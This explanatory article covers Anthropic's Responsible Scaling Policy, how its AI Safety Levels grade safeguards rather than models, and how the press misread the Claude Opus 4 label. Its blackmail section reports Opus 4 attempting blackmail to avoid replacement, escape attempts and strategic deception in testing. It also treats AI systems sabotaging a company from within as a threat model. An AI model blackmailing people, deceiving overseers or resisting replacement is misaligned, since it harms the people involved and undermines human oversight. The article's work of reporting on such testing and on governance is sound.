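In general, the next test comes at almost 4/*b* of the dangerous amount, where *b* is the size of the buffer, so *b* must be greater than 4 for the test to come safely before the danger. With a buffer of 6, the test comes at about two-thirds of the dangerous amount, and effective compute can still grow by half before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this extra room so that training could continue while evaluators worked. If a training run adds 10 units a day, it reaches the test at 396 units on about day 40 and the dangerous amount, 600 units, on day 60, which gives the evaluators about 20 days.

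The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on knowing the dangerous amount, which nobody could measure. Without that number, Anthropic could not know that a model would trigger a test's warning at one-sixth of it. Amodei told the summit that general progress in AI was predictable, but that it was very difficult to predict when AI would acquire a specific skill. For autonomy, Anthropic built in the buffer by using tasks simpler than full replication and requiring success on only half of them, but it did not explain why this would create a sixfold buffer.

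### If the safeguards were not ready

When a test gave a warning, Anthropic had to activate the next level's containment measures before continuing training. If those measures were not ready, it had to pause training and investigate.

If the investigators concluded that the test had been too sensitive and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close, training had to stay paused until the company had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them.

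If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It did not expect to withdraw models often. During a pause in training, customers would keep access to the models that had already passed testing, and the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause.

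The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, if, for instance, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help in the defense. METR suggested a broader exception, under which a developer might continue in some scenarios if it considered its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

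Anthropic enforced the policy itself. A Responsible Scaling Officer reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outside experts with no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of the Trust's first five trustees. The board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, even to avoid a pause, but Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it.

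### One name for models and precautions

Version 1.0 uses "ASL-3" throughout to mean both a level of dangerous capability and the measures that level requires. The list of initial commitments describes ASL-2 as a set of security and safety measures, but the next item describes ASL-3 as dangerous capabilities together with the measures they require. Later pages define "an ASL-3 model" by what it can do and then set out "ASL-3 containment measures".

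Anthropic explained in a footnote that it intended an ASL to "primarily refer to a specific set of safety measures", as a biosafety level does, but found it useful in casual speech to call a model ASL-3 if its capabilities required ASL-3 measures. The two uses give different levels when a company puts ASL-3 protections around a model that needs only ASL-2 measures.

Anthropic's announcement defined each level as a class of "systems", so few readers would have learned the intended meaning from it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI with stronger safety guarantees, accordingly presents ASLs as a way to classify AI systems by capability. It associates ASL-4 and above with human-level and superhuman intelligence, although Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 described a model better than the best humans in only some areas.

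Amodei used the word in the same way. At a later event, transcribed by The Singju Post as *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he explained the biosafety levels as "how dangerous various pathogens are". That describes risk groups, which classify organisms. Ovadya and Whittlestone had conflated the two scales in 2019, when they gave Ebola's risk group as an example of a safety level. In October 2024 Anthropic settled on the footnote's meaning and reserved "ASL" for safeguards.

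## The 2024 revision, which separated capability thresholds from safeguards

In version 2.0 of its policy, effective October 15, 2024, Anthropic split each level into a capability threshold, which is an ability that calls for stronger protection, and an ASL Standard, which is a set of protections. After this change, the term "ASL" referred only to the protections. Biology has a similar division between risk groups and biosafety levels.

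Anthropic explains in the changelog that the new definition lets it match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of "broad model categories". Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to apply every ASL-3 measure to an ASL-3 model, whether the model qualified through misuse or autonomy, so some measures might address a danger the model did not pose. With separate thresholds, the company could choose protections against the harm each capability made possible.

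A threshold can raise the deployment standard, the security standard or both. It can also require a jump of two levels, for example from ASL-2 to ASL-4.

### Thresholds and the standards they require

Version 2.0 had two thresholds, one for CBRN weapons and one for AI research. In version 2.1, effective March 31, 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for state weapons programs and split the AI research threshold in two. Version 2.2 kept all four thresholds.

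| Threshold | Ability | Security standard | Deployment standard | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | None |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improving the weapons work of a moderately resourced state program with expert staff | ASL-4 (expected) | ASL-4 (expected) | None stated |
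| AI R&D-4 | Doing all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | No increase | A written case that Anthropic has contained the risk of the model pursuing its own goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerating progress in AI | ASL-4 at least | No increase stated | A similar written case (expected) |

Anthropic had not written the ASL-4 standards when it set these thresholds. It said only that ASL-4 security would protect model weights against theft by states.

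The two weapons thresholds show how safeguards are matched to capabilities. CBRN-3 concerns the number of people who could carry out an attack. To assess it, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year but start with no expertise. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from such a model, so ASL-3 security does not have to stop a state that is determined to steal it. Anthropic defines CBRN-4 as the ability to raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons program. States would have good reason to steal a model like that, so the security standard has to be higher.

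Version 2.0 set a single threshold for AI research, which a model reached if it could either replace an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. At that threshold, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security and expected to need protection against states too, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Version 2.1 split the threshold in two. Anthropic settled on ASL-3 security for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, which was less than it had expected to need, and kept the higher expectation for those that could dramatically accelerate progress.

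A model reaches the AI R&D-5 threshold if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grows, or looks likely to grow, as much in one year as it typically grew in two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated typical annual growth by multiplying three factors: 4.2 for the computation used in training, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. The product is about 35, so two years of growth is a factor of about 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and using 2 instead would have put the threshold at about 550.

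A capability threshold's number did not always match the ASL it required. CBRN-3 required ASL-3 standards, but there was no AI R&D-3. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4.

The revision set no threshold for some dangerous abilities. Under the 2023 policy, a model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack would have been ASL-3. In versions 2.0 through 2.2, Anthropic listed advanced cyberattacks as an ability to investigate and left open whether it would need stronger safeguards, partly because the same skills help defenders. Anthropic made no commitment on the persuasive power of AI models because it considered the subject too poorly understood.

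### The ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards

The ASL-2 standards largely keep the 2023 measures for that level, such as a usage policy and training models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also filters the data customers use to train a model further and pays people who report universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's restrictions on many kinds of request. The security measures include supplier reviews, visitor logs, staff training, segmented networks and limits on where copies of the weights may be stored.

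At ASL-3, Anthropic has to show that its protections achieve a result. For deployment, they must withstand persistent attempts to misuse "the capability in question", so what the company has to prove depends on which threshold the model reached. Version 2.0 has seven criteria:

- a convincing account of how someone could misuse the system to cause a catastrophe
- several layers of defense, so that one catches what another misses
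- red-teaming in which attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently
- repairs fast enough that a new jailbreak does not meaningfully help an attacker
- monitoring, with a statement in advance of what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable
- rules for giving trusted users a less restricted version
- equivalent protection when a partner company hosts the model

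The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to keep model weights highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic must analyze the threats, follow established security frameworks, plan audits and cover its partners' systems. It expected the work to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

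The two standards also restrict different activities. Anthropic may continue training more capable models once ASL-3 security is in place, even if the deployment standard is not. If Anthropic cannot yet meet the standard a model needs, it may use a temporary measure that gives the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If no such measure is possible, it must replace the model with a less capable one or, where security is the problem, delete the weights.

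Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard by excluding more insiders from the threats it covers. Two capability thresholds used that standard, so Anthropic had to justify the change for each. For CBRN-3, it argued that the main danger is large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal the weights add little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, it argued that the danger generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

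If the second argument is right and theft is not the main danger at AI R&D-4, ASL-3 security is an odd choice for the table's principal requirement. The written case about the model's goals, which has no level number, addresses sabotage much more directly.

### Three models under both policies

Three hypothetical models show the difference between the schemes. The first gives excellent advice on biology and chemistry but is mediocre at programming, and it reaches only CBRN-3. The second reaches AI R&D-4 because it can replace an entry-level AI researcher, but it doesn't reach CBRN-3 because its developers kept weapons-related science out of its training data. The third can complete a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, including most of the sample tasks in the 2023 policy, but it reaches none of the later thresholds.

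| Model | 2023 label | Security in version 2.2 | Deployment in version 2.2 | Further requirement in version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons adviser | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | None |
| AI researcher | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-2 | Written case about the model's goals |
| Programmer | ASL-3 | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | Tests for the full AI research thresholds |

In 2023 all three would have been "ASL-3 models", at least until Anthropic defined ASL-4, and would have needed the same measures. Under that policy, Anthropic had to red-team any ASL-3 model for CBRN and cyber risks before releasing it. World-class weapons experts would have spent dozens of hours questioning the AI-researcher model, which had little weapons knowledge to reveal. It would probably have passed, so the main drawback would have been wasted time. The larger problem is that Anthropic had only sketched a case about a model's own goals,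 and only for ASL-4. The danger this model did pose would therefore have received less scrutiny than its weapons knowledge.

Under version 2.2, the first two models have different requirements. A model that reached both thresholds would have to meet the requirements in both rows. For each standard, Anthropic would apply the highest level that any threshold required, and it would also write the case about the model's goals.

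The rule for models that can program changed in a different way. In 2023, passing half of the sample tasks was enough for ASL-3. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing, and Anthropic aims to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reaches it. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed these abilities did not require ASL-3. That may be right, but it is a judgment about how dangerous the abilities are, and Anthropic could have separated models from safeguards while still requiring ASL-3 security for a model with these abilities.

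### Why the thresholds do not form levels

In version 2.1, about two months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, Anthropic dropped what remained of its 2023 promise to define each level in advance. It said the promise would add unnecessary complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, and to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

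The statement means that abilities in different fields may not develop at the same pace. To define a complete ASL-4 in advance, Anthropic would have had to decide which level of skill in AI research belongs with which level of skill in weapons design. No fact about models determines that pairing, since one model might help a state weapons program but be a poor AI researcher, and another might be the reverse.

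A single number can describe models with very different abilities. With two fields and two thresholds in each, a model can be below both thresholds in a field, past only the first, or past both, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible profiles. If a scheme has three levels and assigns each model the level of its most dangerous ability, one profile falls in the lowest level, three in the middle and five in the highest. Someone who knew only that a model was in the highest level could not tell which of the five profiles it had, or which safeguards it needed. Adding a third field, such as cyberattacks, brings the total to 27 profiles, of which 19 fall in the highest level.

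These counts may overstate the loss, because general-purpose models often improve in many fields together. A developer could also accept the loss and give every model the strictest safeguards that any model at its level needs. This is simple and cautious, but it makes some models more expensive to run and more restricted than their risks justify. If the scheme averaged a model's scores instead, a model with one very dangerous ability could get too little protection.

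Anyone who writes a scheme that gives models a single number therefore has to choose a rule for combining abilities. Safeguards are easier to number because a company designs its own and can make each set include everything in the set below. Even then, Anthropic needed two numbers for each model, one for security and one for deployment, and a written case that did not fit on either scale.

### What Anthropic gave up

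The 2023 label was a simple public signal. Readers who saw that a model was ASL-3 knew that its developer considered it capable of substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, or of working with some autonomy. Under version 2.0, they would need to know which standard had risen, which threshold had led to the change, and whether the model had crossed that threshold or Anthropic had been unable to rule out that it had.

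The old usage also persisted. On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the levels as sets of safety and security measures, and ASL-1 as being for models with very basic capabilities, such as "chess-playing bots". Both statements fit the new definition, but the second can still lead readers to sort models by level.

Version 2.0 also dropped many of the specific controls the 2023 policy had listed for ASL-3. Anthropic called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and said it wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved.

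| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Records of use | Keep for at least 30 days | Keep as necessary |
| Fixing jailbreaks | Promptly, for example within half the time a catastrophe would take | Promptly enough that attackers gain no meaningful help |
| Red-teaming | At least many dozens of expert hours per topic | No set number of hours |
| Use of the model | A limit on requests for each set of login credentials | No stated limit |
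| Insider threats | Controls that need more than one person's approval | Strong controls, not specified |

Anthropic moved some of these details, such as approval by more than one person, to a web page where it gave "non-binding descriptions" of its plans. The page doesn't specify a minimum period for keeping records. Anthropic could change the plans without its board approving a new version of the policy.

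An outcome is a better target than a procedure if someone can measure it, because a company could keep records for 30 days and never look at them. But an outsider can check whether the records exist much more easily than whether attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Version 2.0 added a roughly annual third-party review of Anthropic's compliance with procedures. The review would exclude "substantive outcomes", including those on which the ASL-3 standards now depended.

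The new security standard also did not cover theft by states that specifically target the company, so Anthropic no longer aimed to make theft expensive for them, as it had in 2023. The changelog describes this change as a clarification.

Anthropic's experience supports some of the new flexibility. In its first year under the policy, it completed one round of evaluations three days late, replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and ran tests in one field that were not designed to provide the sixfold safety buffer. The company judged that these lapses created minimal risk at most. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because frequent deadlines had left too little time to improve the tests, and it dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could yet predict it with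 confidence. But all four lapses concerned evaluations, and no model had yet needed ASL-3 safeguards, so the year did not show whether the listed ASL-3 controls would be impractical.

In the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter complained that the decision on whether a model had reached a threshold now depended on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer. Another participant replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its evaluations either, and that the two men could only approve or reject a report in which staff argued that a model was safely below a threshold. The first commenter withdrew part of the criticism but maintained that the old trigger, passing half of a set of tasks, had been more objective.

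That remaining point is fair, although the old trigger was weaker than it looked because Anthropic could overrule a positive result. The new rule puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, but Anthropic also decides whether its own case is convincing.

That case became harder to make as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a sabotage risk report for the model, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

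## The ASL-3 label on Claude Opus 4, and how such labels are misread

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, its first use of them for any model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on testing the model, calls this a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. Several news reports nevertheless treated ASL-3 as a grade Opus 4 had earned, and some linked the label to a test in which the model attempted blackmail.

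### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic began work on the safeguards before any model needed them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, did not require ASL-3, but that the company expected a growing risk that one of its next models would.

The Frontier Red Team tested versions of Opus 4 from various points in training, including some without safety training. Different versions did best in different fields, so the team compiled the scores achieved by any of them. A second team criticized the resulting report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided on ASL-3 and ruled out a need for ASL-4.

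The evidence on weapons was suggestive. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) cites a trial that found a 2.53-fold uplift, which was too close to the threshold for Anthropic to rule out ASL-3.

In its announcement, Anthropic presented the step as a choice, saying that it had "proactively decided" to use ASL-3 and that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. The company may well have decided before the last results came in, but once it could not rule out CBRN-3, its policy did not allow it to release Opus 4 under ASL-2. The step was provisional because Anthropic could remove or adjust the protections if further tests cleared the model.

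The protections against misuse are narrow. Classifiers block material that would help someone through a long series of steps toward a CBRN weapon. Anthropic does not aim to stop every jailbreak, or to keep the model from stating a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

The company uses more than 100 security controls. One of the less common ones limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so the limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying one terabyte would take more than 11 days.

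Some reporters described the decision accurately. Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, described ASL-3 as a set of safety measures and quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Crouse (2025) wrote about security measures around the model in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether Opus 4 strictly required them.

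### A label for safeguards, read as a label for the model

Techzim called ASL-3 a classification and wrote that Anthropic had "escalated" Opus 4 to its highest safety level yet. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* said that under policies like Anthropic's, test results "determine the risk level of the model".

The glossary of Anthropic's policy in force that month defines ASLs as "technical and operational standards for safely training and deploying" frontier models. The policy did not give models a risk level.

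If Anthropic had later shown that Opus 4 was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, it could have moved the model to ASL-2 without changing it. Anyone who took the ASL number as a property of the model would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4 had become less capable.

### A precaution, read as a proven ability

Fortune (2025) wrote that models in Anthropic's third level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds" and are powerful enough to pose significant risks. The same article reported that Anthropic was acting as a precaution and had not ruled out that Opus 4 "could meet the ASL-2 threshold". There was no ASL-2 threshold, because the policy's thresholds mark the point at which ASL-2 is no longer enough. Obsolete went further in its subtitle, writing that Anthropic had released "a model it classified as risky". Kaplan had told TIME that the company was not making that claim.

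Anthropic applies the same safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold as when the model has reached it, so a reader cannot tell from the label which is the case. A commenter on the forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it treated as if it had. The two cases differ only in the evidence. Anyone who cites the Opus 4 label as proof that AI in May 2025 could help novices build biological weapons is claiming more than Anthropic did.

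### Blackmail and other dangers outside the label

The system card for Opus 4 also reported how the model behaved when its interests seemed to be at stake. In one test, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often attempted blackmail. According to Fortune, the only other real option the scenario left it was to accept replacement.

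Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) described this test and then reported that Anthropic was increasing its safeguards. It did not mention weapons, so readers were left to conclude that the blackmail was the reason. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* opened by saying that Anthropic was treating the model as "safety-critical" after tests revealed blackmail and escape attempts, although its next paragraph correctly linked ASL-3 to CBRN weapons. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) covered both the blackmail and ASL-3 but said that the level was largely about weapons.

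The blackmail result appears in the card's chapter on alignment, which covers whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The tests that determine the ASL are in a separate chapter, and Anthropic cites only the model's abilities with CBRN weapons to explain its ASL-3 decision. The safeguards also do not fit the idea that the blackmail result led to the label, because classifiers that look for weapons-related material would not stop a model from writing a threatening email.

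Anthropic handled its other safety findings without changing the ASL. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because it used strategic deception more than any other frontier model the group had studied. Early versions also complied with dangerous instructions, such as requests for help planning terrorist attacks. Fortune reports that Anthropic largely fixed the second problem by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. The 2025 policy formally addressed a model's own goals only at the AI R&D-4 threshold, so a more deceptive model with little knowledge of weapons could have stayed at ASL-2.

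### Why a lower number does not mean a safer model

Axios wrote that Anthropic had classified Opus 4 as "Level 3 on the company's four-point scale", meaning that it posed "significantly higher risk". On this reading, an ASL-2 model is safer than an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Claude Opus 4 but under ASL-2, because it had determined that Sonnet 4's relevant abilities had not improved enough to require ASL-3. Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4 at weapons-related tasks, and its lower ASL number reflected that.

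The risk from a model on sale depends on both its abilities and its protections, and a model with a higher ASL number has stronger protections. Anthropic intends the safeguards for each threshold to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If they work, Opus 4 under ASL-3 need not be more dangerous to the public than Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The ASL number alone is not evidence that they work.

Readers can also infer little about everyday misuse from the label. Anthropic tested for this by giving its models tens of thousands of plainly harmful prompts, on subjects such as cyberattacks, child safety, hate and violence, and measuring how often the models responded harmlessly.

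| Model and safeguards | Harmless responses |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards | 98.43% (± 0.30) |
| Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | 98.76% (± 0.27) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.99% (± 0.23) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.96% (± 0.22) |

When Anthropic reran the biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. The overall rate barely changed, because most of the prompts concerned other subjects. With the safeguards on, Opus 4's rate was within the margin of error of the rates for the two ASL-2 models.

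A separate error is to treat the scale as having only four levels, as Fortune did when it called ASL-4 the highest level of protection. The scale had no fixed top, and in 2023 Anthropic suggested that systems that could fully automate scientific research might rank above ASL-4.

### Who chose the level

Anthropic itself decided to apply the ASL-3 label, but people who know that a government agency publishes the biosafety levels may assume that one also awards ASLs. Axios, Fortune and Techzim all correctly attributed the decision to Anthropic, though they did not discuss the implications at length. Perrigo pointed out that the company, rather than a regulator or lawmaker, judges whether it is complying with its policy, and that breaking the policy carries no external penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation.

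External experts tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4, and Anthropic consulted other outsiders about the final results, but two Anthropic executives made the decision. An ASL is therefore closer to a manufacturer's own safety rating than to a certificate from an independent body.

Each organization writes its own scale, so the numbers do not convert. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 proposal for AI with stronger safety guarantees, suggests in a footnote that ASLs can be understood as a type of Safety Integrity Level (SIL), a rating that engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The comparison works in a general way, since both schemes set stricter requirements where the danger is greater. But under IEC 61508, the main international standard for SILs, each level sets a range for how often a safety function may fail. No ASL specifies such a range, so ASL-3 is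 not equivalent to SIL 3. OpenAI's ratings do not match ASLs either, since they describe a model's capabilities in particular fields.

### Whether ASL-4 means human-level intelligence

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also contains the most consequential misreading of the higher levels, the claim that ASL-4 and above "generally refer to human level and superhuman levels of intelligence".

The text of version 1.0, the policy it was describing, is quite different. Anthropic tentatively set three conditions for ASL-4, which concerned national security risk, survival in the real world and help for a malicious AI program. Any one of them would be enough, and none measures general intelligence. A model that transformed cyberattacks could meet the first condition while being mediocre at law, medicine and running a business. A model that matched an average adult at every mental task might meet none of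 the conditions, because an average adult cannot design a biological weapon or break into a bank.

The mistake may come from Anthropic's comparison of an ASL-4 system to the best humans in some key areas of concern. A hurried reader could shorten that to "human-level", which drops the restriction to areas of concern and replaces the best humans with humans in general. The paper warns that nobody had yet defined these levels in as much detail as the lower ones. Anthropic went further and said it expected its guesses to bear little resemblance to the final version.

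By May 2025 the gloss matched the policy less closely, because ASL-4 now referred to a set of safeguards. Perrigo reported that Anthropic expected to need them for models that posed major national security risks or could carry out AI research without human input. This summarizes the general idea well, but for AI research the policy reserved ASL-4 security for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

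The error matters because people cite the label when arguing about how close AI is to human ability. Someone who accepts the paper's explanation of the label would take an announcement of ASL-4 safeguards to mean that human-level AI had arrived, when the reason for the safeguards might be a single skill in weapons design.

### Reports that Claude Mythos was ASL-4

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally skilled at cyberattacks and cyberdefense, but limited access to it. Several websites cited ASL-4 to explain the decision. Nopex wrote that Claude Mythos had triggered the ASL-4 threshold internally. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Anthropic's Decision to Withhold Mythos Reveals About Frontier Lab Governance* attributed the decision to Anthropic's "ASL-4 safety protocols". AI Prompt Packs reported that a later model, Mythos 5, had set off an ASL-4 protocol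 and that Anthropic had chosen not to release it publicly. TechSociety's *Claude Mythos Preview* labeled the Preview model ASL-3 instead, which it explained as "high catastrophic risk".

The ASL-4 label is almost certainly wrong. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had already dropped the levels for future models, so Mythos had no ASL-4 threshold to reach. The earlier version 2.2 does not support the label either, because it had no threshold for cyberattacks, the ability that made Mythos notable. TechSociety's ASL-3 label is more plausible if it refers to protections carried over from older models, but it would then describe those protections and not the size of the risk.

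The claim about Mythos 5 also conflicts with what happened. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced on June 9 that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get Mythos 5. The general public got the same underlying model that day as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Labels after Opus 4

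A newer model can have a lower ASL number than an older one. In October 2025, nearly five months after releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, under ASL-2. The safeguards depend on a model's abilities, and small models usually have fewer dangerous ones.

Anthropic judges each kind of risk separately for its newest models. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, concludes that the model has "CB-1 capabilities", which means it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. It considers the risk from automated AI research low. It also raised its estimate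 of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

| Model | Date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | September 2023 | ASL-2, as a description of the model |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | ASL-2 standard |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 standard |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 standard; CBRN-3 not ruled out |
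| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 standard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1 capabilities, short of CB-2; low risk from misalignment |

In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice with weapons. In 2026 it went further and judged that another model could. Under the 2025 policy, either finding would have led to an ASL-3 label.

The Fable and Mythos models also show most clearly why a model and its safeguards need separate descriptions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 9, 2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. One number for the underlying model would not show this difference, and a rating of the safeguards would need a different number for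 each release.

### How far Anthropic invited the confusion

Anthropic bears much of the responsibility for the belief that ASLs grade models. In its 2023 policy it wrote that "we classify Claude 2 as ASL-2", and the announcement's definitions, which described levels as kinds of system, remained in use after that policy was replaced. When Opus 4 appeared, seven months after Anthropic had redefined the term, Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* explained the model's label with the 2023 list of systems. Semafor quoted a description of AI systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse", which closely follows the 2023 description of an ASL-3 model.

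The company's newer documents were more careful but not consistent. Its announcement of the Opus 4 safeguards refers throughout to ASL-3 protections, standards and measures. But in the system card, Anthropic writes that it cannot rule out "ASL-3 risks" and that Sonnet 4 remained below the "ASL-3 thresholds of concern". In both phrases, ASL-3 again means a degree of danger. The correct name for the threshold was "CBRN-3".

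The name can also mislead. "AI Safety Level 3" sounds like a measurement of how safe an AI is, so a newcomer could reasonably guess that a higher number means a safer AI. "Safeguard level" would have been harder to misread.

Anthropic is less to blame for the other errors. It put the blackmail test and the weapons tests in different chapters, stated plainly that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and never said the scale ended at four.

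### How to read an ASL label

1. Check the date. Before October 15, 2024, the number may describe a model or its safeguards. From then until February 24, 2026, it describes only safeguards. If a report gives a later model an ASL, look for the label in that model's system card before relying on it.
2. Find out whether it covers deployment, security or both. For Opus 4 it covered both.
3. Identify the threshold behind it, which for Opus 4 was CBRN-3.
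4. Look for the finding. Anthropic may have concluded that the model reached the threshold, or only that it could not rule this out, as with Opus 4.
5. Look up other dangers separately. Deception, cyberattacks and everyday misuse have their own parts of the Opus 4 system card, and its ASL does not summarize them.

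## The 2026 policy, which keeps levels only for present safeguards

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective February 24, 2026, does not define ASL-4 or promise to do so. According to an appendix that remains in the current version, the company still uses ASLs to describe protections it already maintains for existing models. For future models, it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid", so it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. ASL-3 now refers to one particular set of protections, and Anthropic never finished defining the levels above it.

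Anthropic also introduced two regular publications. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which the company says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe what Anthropic's models can do, how the company protects them, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. They also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

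Four revisions followed within five months, and none restored the levels. On April 2 Anthropic added that it might pause development or deployment even where the policy did not require it. On April 29 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. On May 26 it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4, effective July 8, revised the threshold for automated research. It also reduced guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic appears to have published no later version as of early December 2026.

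### Thresholds, plans and recommendations

The new policy centers on a table that lists, for each dangerous ability, Anthropic's own plans and, separately, its recommendations for every frontier developer. Anthropic says it will use the recommendations to guide its planning and public policy work, but that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

| Threshold in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
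|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help for people with a basic technical background | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: replacing the rare experts needed to develop them | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use; advice to policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
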